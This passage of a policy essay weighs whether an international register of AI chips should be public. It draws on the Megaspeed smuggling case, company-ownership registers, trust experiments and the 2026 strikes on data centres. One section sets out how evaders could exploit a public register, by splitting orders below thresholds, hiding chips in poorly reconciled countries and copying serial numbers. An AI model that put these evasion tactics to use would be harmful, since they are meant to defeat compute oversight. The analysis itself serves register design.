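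Subtraction works better for a single company, where the totals are smaller. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000, which left about 50,000 missing, or 37%. No plausible counting error is that large. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Investigators could use the gap to decide where to look, but someone still had to count the chips in person.

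### What more readers add

Suppose the registrar has a 60% chance of noticing a hidden project, and each outside reader has a 10% chance. If their chances are independent, the registrar and *n* outside readers all miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.9^*n*. The chance that somebody notices rises from 60% to 76% with five outside readers, and to 95% with twenty.

But the outsiders will mostly be reading the same register. Suppose half of all hidden projects leave no sign in it, because their entries are false but consistent. Each outsider has a 20% chance of detecting a project in the other half, so the average is still 10%. Twenty outsiders now raise the total only to 80%, and a thousand more would add almost nothing, since none of them can detect the first half. A reader who knows something that isn't in the register would help more.

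Readers also raise false alarms. If twenty readers each suspect 1% of 5,000 honest holders, the registrar could receive 1,000 mistaken tips.

Several kinds of outsider do have knowledge of their own. A technician may know that a hall holds 8,000 chips but can't find out that the employer declared 2,000 unless the register is public. A rival competing for the same chips may hear who else is buying, and people living nearby hear the generators. Rahman adds that an evader with hundreds of small sites needs a large workforce to install and maintain the chips, and any of those workers could report it. A whistleblower programme can collect such reports without a public register, but the worker has to realise that there is something to report.

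In the Megaspeed affair, for example, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators that housed Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald reports that two of the eight said they didn't have them. If a public register had listed the locations, those two operators could have objected as soon as the entries appeared.

Journalists and researchers have also found signs of restricted chips reaching China in open records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that six months of Chinese government records show universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Trade data showed 50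 more shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Outsiders can therefore find real cases in open records, but the cases Kondi found are a tiny part of the estimated total.

Some of the signs are ambiguous. The analyst Lennart Heim noticed in Taiwan's public statistics that monthly computer exports to Malaysia had risen 366% in a year, to $1.87 billion. Tom's Hardware observed that this could have meant smuggling or a boom in Malaysian data centres.

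The best argument for letting outsiders see the register may be that a registrar can notice something suspicious and do nothing. Chipmakers would supply much of its data, and member governments may want to protect their own companies. Grunewald writes that after a Megaspeed executive was detained in Singapore, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. This doesn't show that anyone tried to suppress the case, but officials can drop one more easily if nobody else knows it exists.

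This is a good reason to let somebody outside the registrar see the entries, but not necessarily everybody, since other treaty governments or vetted researchers could also raise the alarm. Full publication would also let technicians, neighbours and data-centre operators see them. These people would be unlikely to apply for access because they don't know that anything is wrong.

### Whether being noticed stops anyone

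In October 2025, The New York Times reported suspicions that Megaspeed was smuggling chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company that June, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Tavenner reports that chip designers often sell through several middlemen, so one company's refusal to sell may not be enough to keep its chips from a buyer.

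Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data-centre operator DayOne dropped a Megaspeed unit called Speedmatrix in December 2026, after the US government put the unit on its trade blacklist. DayOne acted on that official decision fourteen months after the earlier newspaper story, and a developer could have finished four 90-day training runs in that time.

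The facts are still in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate in December that the company had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia, but admitted that it had blacklisted Megaspeed over suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Exposure may achieve even less in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and American officials can't simply remove them. Bloomberg (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

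Publication might deter some developers even where detection would come too late to intervene. Suppose a developer gains a fixed amount from a secret project and pays a penalty if caught. At a 60% chance of detection, the project is not worth the risk if the penalty is more than 1.67 times the gain. If extra readers raise that chance to 80%, the threshold falls to 1.25 times. This changes the decision only for developers whose penalty lies between those two figures, because those facing a larger penalty were already deterred and those facing a smaller one will go ahead anyway.

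Exposure can badly hurt a commercial cloud company, which could lose lenders, customers and suppliers. A government running a secret military project has much less to fear from publicity. Baker and colleagues list what other states could do about a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls and abandoning the agreement themselves. Those steps depend on governments believing the evidence and being willing to act on it. Public evidence may help convince them, but it may not make them more willing to act.

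### What evaders could learn

Evaders can read a public register too. If it showed every transfer and every later correction, an evader could sort past purchases by size, country and reseller, and see which ones the registrar never queried. Suppose orders under 500 chips had never led to a correction. An evader who wanted 50,000 chips could then place just over a hundred orders below that size. The evader could also calculate the unexplained remainder for each country and hide chips where it was already large. If the register published serial numbers, evaders could copy valid ones onto other machines.

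Evaders can learn some of this even if the register is closed. The law has to state its reporting thresholds, and a company can test the register by filing its own entries late to see how the registrar responds. A hostile intelligence service might also steal a closed register, which would let evaders read it while honest outsiders still couldn't. Even in a public register, an uncorrected entry is weak evidence that a buyer has escaped notice, because the registrar may be watching the buyer without changing the entry. And more than a hundred front companies would leave traces, such as shared directors and addresses, for someone like Kondi to find.

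Publishing some fields of the register would help an evader much more than publishing others. A technician or data-centre operator could spot a false entry from the names of owners and tenants, the sites that house the chips, and rough chip numbers, and these details reveal little about how the registrar works. Few honest readers could check serial numbers or the history of corrections, but an evader could use them to work out which purchases attract attention.

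## What public company-ownership registers show about exposing concealment

Some governments already let anyone search a register of company owners. People can hide that they own a house or bank account by putting it in a company's name, and a register of beneficial owners is meant to name the person behind the company. Nearly 100 countries had set one up by February 2025, according to *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025). In 2023, only about 32 countries let the public read theirs, according to *CJEU* (Zigo, 2023).

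### The UK register

Since 2016, British companies have had to tell Companies House, the government's company registrar, who their "persons with significant control" are. These are mainly people who hold more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and anyone who controls the company in some other way. Anyone can look up a company for free or download the whole register.

For years Companies House published more or less whatever companies sent it, and many companies filed nothing at all. Setting up a company took less proof of identity than getting a library card, and investigators found that fraudsters had used names such as Donald Duck and "Adolf Tooth Fairy Hitler". Readers could easily spot these names as false, but a plausible invented name would have looked like any other entry. The number of false names they caught therefore doesn't show how many they missed.

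Missing and circular entries are easier to find, because a computer can search for them. In a circular entry, company A names company B as its owner and B names A. Both have filled in the form, but neither entry leads to a person. Global Witness, the campaign group that first assessed the quality of the register, also developed a set of warning signs. Collin and colleagues drew on these to make a list of 12, including an address shared with many other companies, owners based in tax havens, and a declaration that the company has no beneficial owner. None of these signs proves that a company is hiding its owner. Many honest small firms, for example, use their accountant's address.

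For the first eight years that the register was public, readers who found a false entry could do little except complain. Companies House had little power to challenge doubtful filings until 2024, when new powers under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 took effect. Bad publicity may have helped bring about this reform.

Public registers have exposed hidden owners. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch discovered that the Czech prime minister had been the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company (Transparency International EU, *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union*, 2026). The evidence came from Slovakia's register, which Czech campaigners couldn't have read if each state's entries had been visible only to its own officials. But nobody knows what share of hidden owners such searches find, or how many of the owners they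 find were already known to the authorities.

Some owners seem to leave when they have to give their names. New registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm popular with money launderers, fell by more than 70% once the partnerships had to report their owners, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program on stemming the tide of dirty money into US real estate*. In Luxembourg, more companies closed than opened in 2020, the year after its public register began, which had never happened before. But 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and neither figure has a comparison group.

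### Houses bought through tax havens

British property is a better test. In early 2022, companies based in tax havens owned about 179,000 properties in England and Wales. Just after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the government revived an old plan to make overseas companies that owned UK land name their beneficial owners in a public register. Parliament passed the law within weeks, and the register opened on 1 August. A regulated third party had to verify each owner's identity. A company that refused to register couldn't get legal title to a new property, and penalties ranged from daily fines to five years in prison.

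Collin and colleagues compared purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by companies from other foreign jurisdictions, before and after February 2022. Their estimate is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

effect = (havens after − havens before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose monthly purchases fell from 20 to 12 in the average haven and from 5 to 4 elsewhere. The estimated effect would be a drop of 8 − 1 = 7 purchases a month. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed purchases equally in both groups, as higher interest rates might have.

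The real estimate was about 3.6 fewer properties bought a month for each haven, together worth £4.8 million. Across 53 havens, that comes to £255 million a month, or around £5.6 billion by the end of 2023. The total depends heavily on Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands, which accounted for roughly 80% of the value of all purchases. Without those five, the total is about £550 million.

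Sanctions on Russia began in the same weeks and might alone have caused the fall. To check, the researchers dropped the havens most popular with Russians from the analysis, one after another. On most measures, they could drop 10 to 13 before the result lost statistical significance. Purchases also kept falling after the register opened in August, by which time the first shock of the war had passed.

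People who already owned property through havens mostly kept it. Their companies' total holdings fell only about 5% relative to those of other foreign companies, and sales did not noticeably rise. Many of these owners had little reason to sell, because the public register still didn't name them. If a trust owned the company, the trust's beneficiaries had to be disclosed to the tax authority but not to the public. Five siblings who each owned 20% of a company all fell below the reporting threshold. Other owners paid nominees to be named on the paperwork in their place.

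Collin and colleagues measured how many owners were visible by following each ownership chain in the register's entries for about 31,000 companies until it reached a person or a British company, or could be traced no further. About 9% of the companies had filed no owner at all. Among the rest, haven companies looked more open than others, because 73% of them led to a person or a British company, compared with 66% of the others. After the researchers removed suspected nominees and people who appeared only behind trust or nominee firms, the figures fell to 42% for haven companies and 65% for the others.

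That correction is rough because it treats everyone with an address in a tax haven as a nominee, so it excludes a Jersey resident who really does own a flat in London. But the London School of Economics' *Offshore Structuring Briefing 2026* (2026) also found a named owner for only 52% of the properties it analysed. Holdings tended to fall least in the havens where the fewest owners were visible, which suggests that the law had less effect on people who could still hide their ownership.

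### Names collected but not published

The US Treasury tried collecting owners' names without publishing them. From 2016, its Geographic Targeting Orders required companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The orders began in Manhattan and Miami and eventually covered just over 20 counties.

*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) compared purchases in those counties with purchases elsewhere, before and after each order took effect. It used records of 39 million property transactions between 2014 and 2019, according to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory. It found no evidence that companies bought fewer homes with cash.

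| | UK register of overseas owners | US Geographic Targeting Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read the names | Anyone | The Treasury, which rarely shared them |
| What the rule covered | All property owned by overseas companies | Companies' cash purchases of homes above a set price, in selected counties |
| Existing owners | Had to register by January 2023 | Exempt |
| Checks and enforcement | Identity checks, loss of title, fines, prison | Weak |
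| Measured result | Fewer purchases through tax havens | No detectable change |

Collin and colleagues argue that publicity explains part of the difference. A buyer who doubted that Companies House would check anything still had to worry about journalists, who have since written dozens of stories using the British register. But the researchers concede that they can't test this directly, and the two rules differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of publicity. An American buyer could avoid the order by taking out a mortgage or buying in a county it didn't cover. The researchers also suggest that poor enforcement and checking may have weakened the American rule.

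The British study was also more likely to detect an effect, because it could single out companies from tax havens. In the American data, 99.5% of companies gave a US address, so addresses did little to distinguish buyers with something to hide from other buyers.

The timing also doesn't show whether public access caused the drop in British purchases. They fell as soon as the government announced the law, before anyone could read an entry. Buyers may have feared newspapers, but they may equally have feared tax inspectors, who could have read a closed register too. The American result suggests that collecting names may achieve little by itself. It doesn't show that the British law would have failed with a closed register, the same penalties, and officials who read the filings.

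A cleaner test would compare one register before and after public access began or ended, while the other rules stayed the same. A ruling by the EU's highest court in November 2022 created conditions close to these.

### The judgment in WM and Sovim

A 2015 EU directive opened company-ownership registers to anyone who could show a "legitimate interest", and a 2018 directive opened them to the general public. Two companies in Luxembourg objected. One was a property company whose beneficial owner, known in the case as WM, often travelled to unstable countries with high crime. It argued that a public entry exposed him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. The other, Sovim, argued that publishing any owner's details violated the right to privacy. Luxembourg's registrar rejected both objections, and the local court that heard the companies' complaints referred the matter to the EU's Court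 of Justice.

The judges had to balance the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing with the rights to private life and data protection. They considered the intrusion on these rights serious, according to *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case. An unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances and keep and share copies of the information. Zigo adds that an entry can help a reader profile someone's wealth and the countries and industries they invest in.

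The judges agreed that public access helped to prevent money laundering, and that this aim could justify even a serious intrusion. They didn't accept transparency as a sufficient aim in itself, since that principle mainly concerns public bodies. They concluded that public access went further than necessary. Journalists and campaigners already had a legitimate interest under the 2015 rule, so the 2018 rule had to be justified by the benefit of giving everyone else access. The European Commission said it had dropped the condition because "legitimate interest" was hard to define. The judges replied that this difficulty didn't justify giving everyone access, and that any extra benefit didn't make up for the extra intrusion.

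They also objected to the directive's wording, which let states publish further details without a clear limit. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pitruzzella, had thought the intrusion moderate. He would have kept public access to a fixed list of basic details, provided readers registered first, so that an owner in danger could find out who had looked them up.

The judgment is weakest in its estimate of the extra benefit of public access. Hardly anyone had tried to measure that benefit at the time, and the British property study came later. The conclusion also depends on whether people with a legitimate interest can get access in practice.

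### Access for people with a legitimate interest

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers the day after the judgment, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *EU Court of Justice decision to "invalidate" transparency in beneficial ownership*. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* found that, a year later, journalists and campaigners in 13 of the 27 member states either had no access or often faced complicated requirements to get it.

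A 2024 directive should make access easier. It presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics have a legitimate interest if their work is connected with money laundering or the crimes behind it. Once approved, they can search the whole register instead of asking about one company at a time. Registrars must answer applications within 12 working days and provide historical data, including past owners. Member states had until July 2026 to write these rules into national law.

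A register can expose much more concealment when people can search all of it. Estonia's is still open to everyone, and *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) describes how a search for a person can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner. A reader who must name the company first can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to find a connection they didn't already suspect.

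Transparency International, which campaigns for open registers, tried to get access to company-ownership registers in 14 countries under the older national rules. Its *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that Sweden granted access immediately, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Ireland refused because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Hungary refused after four months. Germany still hadn't answered a request it received in March 2025 when the group published its results. Lithuania asked for a form with more than 20 questions, and Finland charged €200 for general access.

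Many countries are late in adopting the new rules. On 25 September 2026 the Commission sent formal letters to 18 member states, including France, Germany and Luxembourg, that had missed deadlines or failed to report their changes. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that they had until 25 November to comply. Estonia's government admitted in November that it was late too. Under its new rules, owners could learn that a journalist had looked them up, though not which one, and this could warn a fraudster to start moving money.

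The Court of Justice of the European Union has not softened its position on public access. Its *Anti-money laundering* (2026) announced a judgment that approved access to information about Italian trust arrangements for those with a legitimate interest. In September the court considered a Latvian law that put the personal details of every shareholder in a public limited company online for anyone to download. EU law rules out such disclosure unless access is subject to some condition, according to the court's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all shareholders* (2026).

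### How well the comparison fits chips

These judgments protect individuals, but most large holders of AI chips are companies. In the invented entry for Zaragoza, the privacy ruling would probably prevent an EU registrar from publishing Claire Beaumont's name, but not the names of Tarn Leasing or Halden Labs. The biggest holders may have no such individual owner to name. Nobody owns a quarter of Microsoft, for example.

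Leaving the beneficial owner out of a public chip register could be a serious omission for smaller holders. A reader who found Tarn Leasing in the register would want to know who owned it. Tarn is Dutch, so before November 2022 the reader could have looked up its owner in the Dutch ownership register. Now the reader would have to show an interest in preventing money laundering, which somebody investigating a suspicious AI cluster might not have.

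Another pending case could affect chips more directly. In May 2026, a Luxembourg court sent the Court of Justice new questions about when an owner may have an entry hidden, as Chambers' *Act II before the CJEU* (2026) explains. They include whether an owner can still claim protection if the information is already public elsewhere, and whether a risk to a state's security counts or only a risk to the owner. If a risk to state security counts, chip owners with military customers could cite it when asking to have their entries hidden.

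A chip registrar would have far less to check than Companies House, which deals with millions of companies. Five American firms hold most of the compute that outsiders can trace, and a small staff could verify who they are without the public's help. Public scrutiny would be more useful for the many smaller cloud companies, among which a front company is easier to miss.

Officials can also count chips, whereas they can check an owner's name only against other paperwork. But a count won't show whether the company that owns the chips is acting for somebody else, so nominees would be as much of a problem as they are in property ownership.

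Buyers of British property needed the Land Registry to record their title, and it could refuse. A chip register would lack this advantage because a chip works whether or not anyone has recorded its owner. The registrar would have to rely on sellers to insist on a name. EU law will take a similar approach to some luxury goods. By July 2027, foreign companies that buy certain cars costing at least €250,000, which is less than the price of eight high-end AI chips, will have to report their beneficial owners, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

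The fall in British purchases is weaker evidence about people who would break the law to get chips. It shows that some buyers who had been able to hide legally stopped buying when the law changed, but they could invest in Dubai instead. A developer who needs thousands of advanced chips has fewer alternatives, and a smuggler would not file an entry at all.

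## The argument that publication builds trust

The non-profit proposal lists public trust among its reasons for opening the register, but it doesn't specify who would trust whom. Ordinary people might come to trust AI companies and the officials who regulate them, governments might come to trust each other's declarations, or anyone who doubted the registrar might be able to check its work. A register could achieve one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

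### Public trust in companies and regulators

Suppose a company reports all 60,000 of its chips on time while a front company holds another 20,000 on its behalf. Someone who reads the register entry may mistakenly trust the company more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, distinguishes being trusted from deserving trust, and argues that trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and he defrauded them. Pollsters can easily measure who is trusted, but it is much harder to find out who deserves trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

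Publication can build deserved trust only if people learn something from the register, probably through the news, that gives them good reason to think better of the companies or the regulator. If the register showed that a company had far more chips than it had admitted, public trust in the company ought to fall.

O'Neill makes her main criticism of transparency in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She argues that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes secrecy without necessarily removing deception. It can even encourage deception, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". A chip holder could complete every entry in a fully public register and still deceive readers by naming a nominee as its owner. In O'Neill's view, people can place trust sensibly when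 they can trace a claim to its source and check it, but hardly anyone can check whether a building near Zaragoza contains 20,000 chips.

The public could rely on journalists or technicians to check the register, but people would then have to trust those experts, as O'Neill points out about expert advice generally. Her historical evidence is weaker. She observes that trust seems to have declined as transparency has increased, but in the same lectures she doubts that trust has fallen at all, since people who tell pollsters they distrust institutions keep using them.

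Experiments can isolate the effect of information better than trends can. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of transparency in trust in government*, ran three experiments with students in the Netherlands and three in South Korea. The Dutch students read web pages about a municipality's work on air pollution, and the Koreans read about their central government's work on identity theft. Control groups read nothing. Everyone then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on a five-point scale. These are the average ratings for competence, with the control group's first:

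| What the students read | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials made a decision | 3.38 → 3.28 | 2.66 → 1.73* |
| A policy's good and bad sides | 3.22 → 3.02 | 2.37 → 1.97* |
| Good results of a policy | 3.15 → 3.23 | 2.93 → 3.23 |
| Bad results of a policy | 3.15 → 3.07 | 2.93 → 1.87* |

Only the differences marked with an asterisk were statistically significant, and all were negative. Ratings of honesty did not change significantly in either country, although one might expect openness to make a government look more honest.

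The groups were small, with fewer than 20 Korean students in each group of the experiment on results. The researchers attribute the difference between the countries partly to national culture, but the students also read about different problems and levels of government.

Other research is more favourable to transparency. A meta-analysis of 436 results from 49 studies found that transparency raises trust in government on average, though the effect was small, at 0.13. The effect was weaker for information published online, as a chip register would be.

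The experiment closest to a chip register tested whether people trust an industry more when regulators publish information about its companies. *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024) reports on a survey of 5,303 people in the Netherlands, covering consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear plant safety. The disclosures raised trust slightly, but the effect depended on the industry and on how the researchers presented the information.

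Regulators can also be open about their own decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues studied the effect of this on 1,546 Dutch adults in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019). They told some participants about a regulator's choice between punishing a rule-breaker and showing leniency. Learning about the choice raised trust in the education and healthcare inspectorates but not in the financial markets authority.

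Most people would never open a chip register and would at most know that it was public. *Latent transparency and trust in government*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, reports two American experiments on whether awareness of freedom-of-information rights makes people trust government agencies more. This awareness generally made no difference or lowered trust slightly.

Readers may also suspect that a discloser has been selective about which facts to reveal. *Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency* (Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a Turkish university in which good news made an institution seem more trustworthy but also made the disclosure seem more biased, which offset some of the gain. Bad news had the opposite effects. A register that collects the same information from every holder leaves less room for choosing flattering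 facts, so it might arouse less suspicion.

None of these experiments involved AI chips, but they suggest that publishing the register would change public trust only a little, and could either raise or lower it. Explaining the entries might help more than publishing them. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that, for decisions made by algorithms, explaining the algorithm affected trust more than making it accessible did.

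### Trust between states

A state that limits its AI development while its rivals carry on could put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that states may refuse limits unless they can verify that others comply.

A declaration alone gives them little reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is hiding a large cluster. The rival then declares 100,000 chips, all within the agreed limit. An honest rival would declare that number, but so would a cheating one, so the government should still think the chance is 30%. Now suppose that inspectors, who would find a hidden cluster 70% of the time, search and find nothing. The chance that the rival is cheating falls to:

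(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%

The numerator is the chance that the rival is cheating and the inspectors missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the rival is honest. The result is the same whether or not the public can read the declaration.

The declaration is still useful because it gives the inspectors a number to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this kind of verification to a tax audit. A tax return is more believable when the tax office might examine the accounts behind it.

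Inspectors could start work with existing methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines states' accounts of their nuclear material with inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. Under this proposal, chips would have to be switched off if verifiers couldn't be sure what they were doing. At sensitive sites, foreign inspectors could get less physical access and rely more on automated checks.

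All of this can happen in confidence. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, that rival states could vet a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared work, without exposing a company's models or code. They also recommend narrow, non-public channels for whistleblowers, and treat satellite images and other open-source information as less robust supplements. So a rival state needs to see the entries and inspect the sites, but the register doesn't have to be public for it to do so.

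Publication matters more to those outside the agreement. Suppose twenty states sign and Brazil does not. If the register were public, Brazil could compare the entries with its own customs records and intelligence instead of having to take the signatories' word for what they held. Citizens of the signatory states could also press their governments to act on a suspicious entry that diplomats would prefer to ignore.

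But Brazil still couldn't check the declarations itself. It might learn more from a short public statement that inspectors had confirmed each state's total to within 1% than from thousands of unverified entries. The statement would reassure Brazil only if Brazil trusted the inspectors.

### Checking the registrar

A registrar can make mistakes or favour particular companies. If its findings could cut a holder off from new chips, favouritism would be worth a lot of money. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, and that risk is a reason to let outsiders check whoever does the governing.

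Even in a closed register, holders can correct their own entries if the registrar lets them see those entries. A public register also lets people check entries that aren't theirs. A supplier that services 8,000 chips for a customer would notice if the register showed that the customer had sold 3,000 of them. A competitor might notice that the registrar had mistakenly classed a large AI company as a low-risk owner and stopped tracking its chips, which the company itself would have no reason to complain about.

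Favouritism is especially hard to prove without comparisons. Under the non-profit proposal's deposit scheme, a holder of 10,000 chips at $40,000 each would have $20 million at stake. Suppose the registrar keeps $5 million of one company's deposit because of late entries but lets another company off for the same offence. The first company can't show that the registrar treated it unfairly unless it can find out what happened to the other.

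This version of the trust argument best meets O'Neill's standard, because suppliers and competitors can check the entries against their own records and knowledge. O'Neill thinks the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, since every check depends on trusting somebody. An open register wouldn't change that, but people who distrusted the registrar would no longer have to rely on an auditor the registrar had chosen. They still couldn't catch it conspiring with a holder to leave out chips nobody else knew about.

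However, outsiders may not find the register useful enough to check. Dutch public bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use to make decisions. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who built or used these registers and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that public bodies disclosed selectively, and that neither campaigners nor oversight authorities found the registers useful. But she also found signs that having to publish could make public bodies use algorithms more responsibly. According to Utrecht University's account of her wider research, *Algorithmic transparency in government*, organisations that have to show how they use algorithms often improve them.

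A chip register should be easier to check than that, because most entries involve both a buyer and a seller, and neither can quietly omit a sale that the other reports. The more serious difficulty is that records of penalties, exemptions and corrections, which can reveal favouritism, could also show evaders what the registrar overlooks. An independent auditor or appeals court could examine these records in confidence instead, as long as governments with favourites to protect didn't choose the auditor. The registrar could also publish its reasons for each penalty or exemption after the case closed, so that companies could compare their treatment without learning about live investigations.

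### Citizens' claim to know

There is also a democratic argument for publication, which doesn't depend on trust. Large holdings of AI chips give their owners economic and political power, and citizens have a claim to know who has power over them. If the register showed that a few companies held even more compute than people thought, the public might trust those companies less. That would count against publication if the aim were to build trust, but citizens would still have a claim to know.

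The claim that chips confer power is fairly easy to defend. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip's owner can physically exclude others from using it, and argue that whoever allocates compute can influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Because ownership is so concentrated, a few executives have much of that influence.

It is harder to show that this gives citizens a right to see private companies' records. Democracies let people keep much of their wealth private, and in *WM and Sovim* the EU's highest court held that the principle of transparency mainly concerns public bodies. A defender of publication could answer that a company with millions of chips can affect a whole country, much as a public body can. This applies to Google but not to a university with 200 chips, so it supports publishing only the records of owners above a certain size, rather than a fully public register.

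Even for the largest holders, citizens need only some of the register's fields. A voter who thinks Google has too much compute, or a member of parliament drafting a law about it, needs to know roughly how much Google has and how that compares with everyone else, but not the address of each data centre or the name of each tenant. A yearly total for each company, including its subsidiaries, would give them most of what they could reasonably ask for.

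OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear in a list of totals by owner, though, because they mostly rent their chips. The registrar could fill this gap by also publishing how much compute each of the largest users rents in total, without naming the providers or the sites where the chips are.

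## The argument that publication helps attackers

A yearly total for each company wouldn't help a saboteur choose a building. A fully public register might, because it could list the building, the number of chips inside and the company renting them. The argument against publishing such details has four premises:

1. Some people want to damage, rob or spy on AI data centres.
2. They lack information that the register holds.
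3. Having that information would make an attack likelier or more harmful.
4. The extra harm would outweigh the benefits of publication.

The events of 2026 leave little doubt that data centres have enemies. It is less clear how much those enemies would learn from a public register, and whether what they learned would change their actions.

### Advice against collecting hardware data

The clearest statement of the argument comes from *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis. It proposed a different kind of register, in which governments would list the most capable AI models. The researchers considered making developers report where their data centres are and exactly what hardware is inside, but advised against it. They warned that locations could guide a physical attack, sabotage or espionage, and that the types and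 amounts of hardware could help hackers break into a particular data centre. They also expected developers to resist, and saw no clear, immediate use for the data.

McKernon and colleagues propose a registry closed to the public, and they don't want governments to hold these details even in confidence. Developers would still report the total computing capacity of the clusters behind each model, whether they run the model on their own premises or in the cloud, and the name of any cloud provider. With less conviction, McKernon and colleagues also recommend collecting the number of AI chips, their makers and models, and any major expansion.

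That list includes types and amounts of hardware, which they had just described as useful to hackers, so in practice they object mostly to recording locations. Their registry would also describe each developer's cybersecurity measures, which would probably be more useful to a hacker than a chip count. Although a model registry may have no clear use for hardware data, a chip register needs it to find missing chips.

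### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain that morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, meaning computing that any customer can rent.

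The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Payment, banking and consumer services failed in the UAE and the wider region. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had recovered using backups or copies in other regions.

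Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted to identify the data centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The Iranian news agency Tasnim then published the Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. RUSI's analysts suggest other motives, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf, hurting companies that drive the American stock market, and disrupting ordinary life. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

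A public chip register would not have helped Iran find the buildings, since it evidently knew where they were, and their owners were household names. The largest AI sites are also too big to hide. The original plan for Stargate UAE, which Iran has explicitly threatened, covered ten square miles. Iran would have learned little about a general cloud site from a count of its AI chips, because banks and shops do much of their work there on ordinary processors.

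RUSI considers it highly unlikely, however, that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using those data centres, because cloud companies don't publish who their clients are or where they run each client's work. If a public register had shown the US military renting chips in one of them, Iran would have had a stronger military reason to strike it. Iran might also have had a better legal case, because a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians can be a lawful target under certain conditions.

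A register that showed only civilian tenants would have made the strike harder to defend, but it probably wouldn't have prevented it, because frightening investors and disrupting payments didn't depend on who the tenants were. The tenant's name can also mislead. Palantir, a software company, created the US military's Maven system, which runs on Amazon's cloud, so the entry for its chips might name only Palantir or Amazon. Cloud companies can also move work between buildings with little or no interruption.

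### Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania

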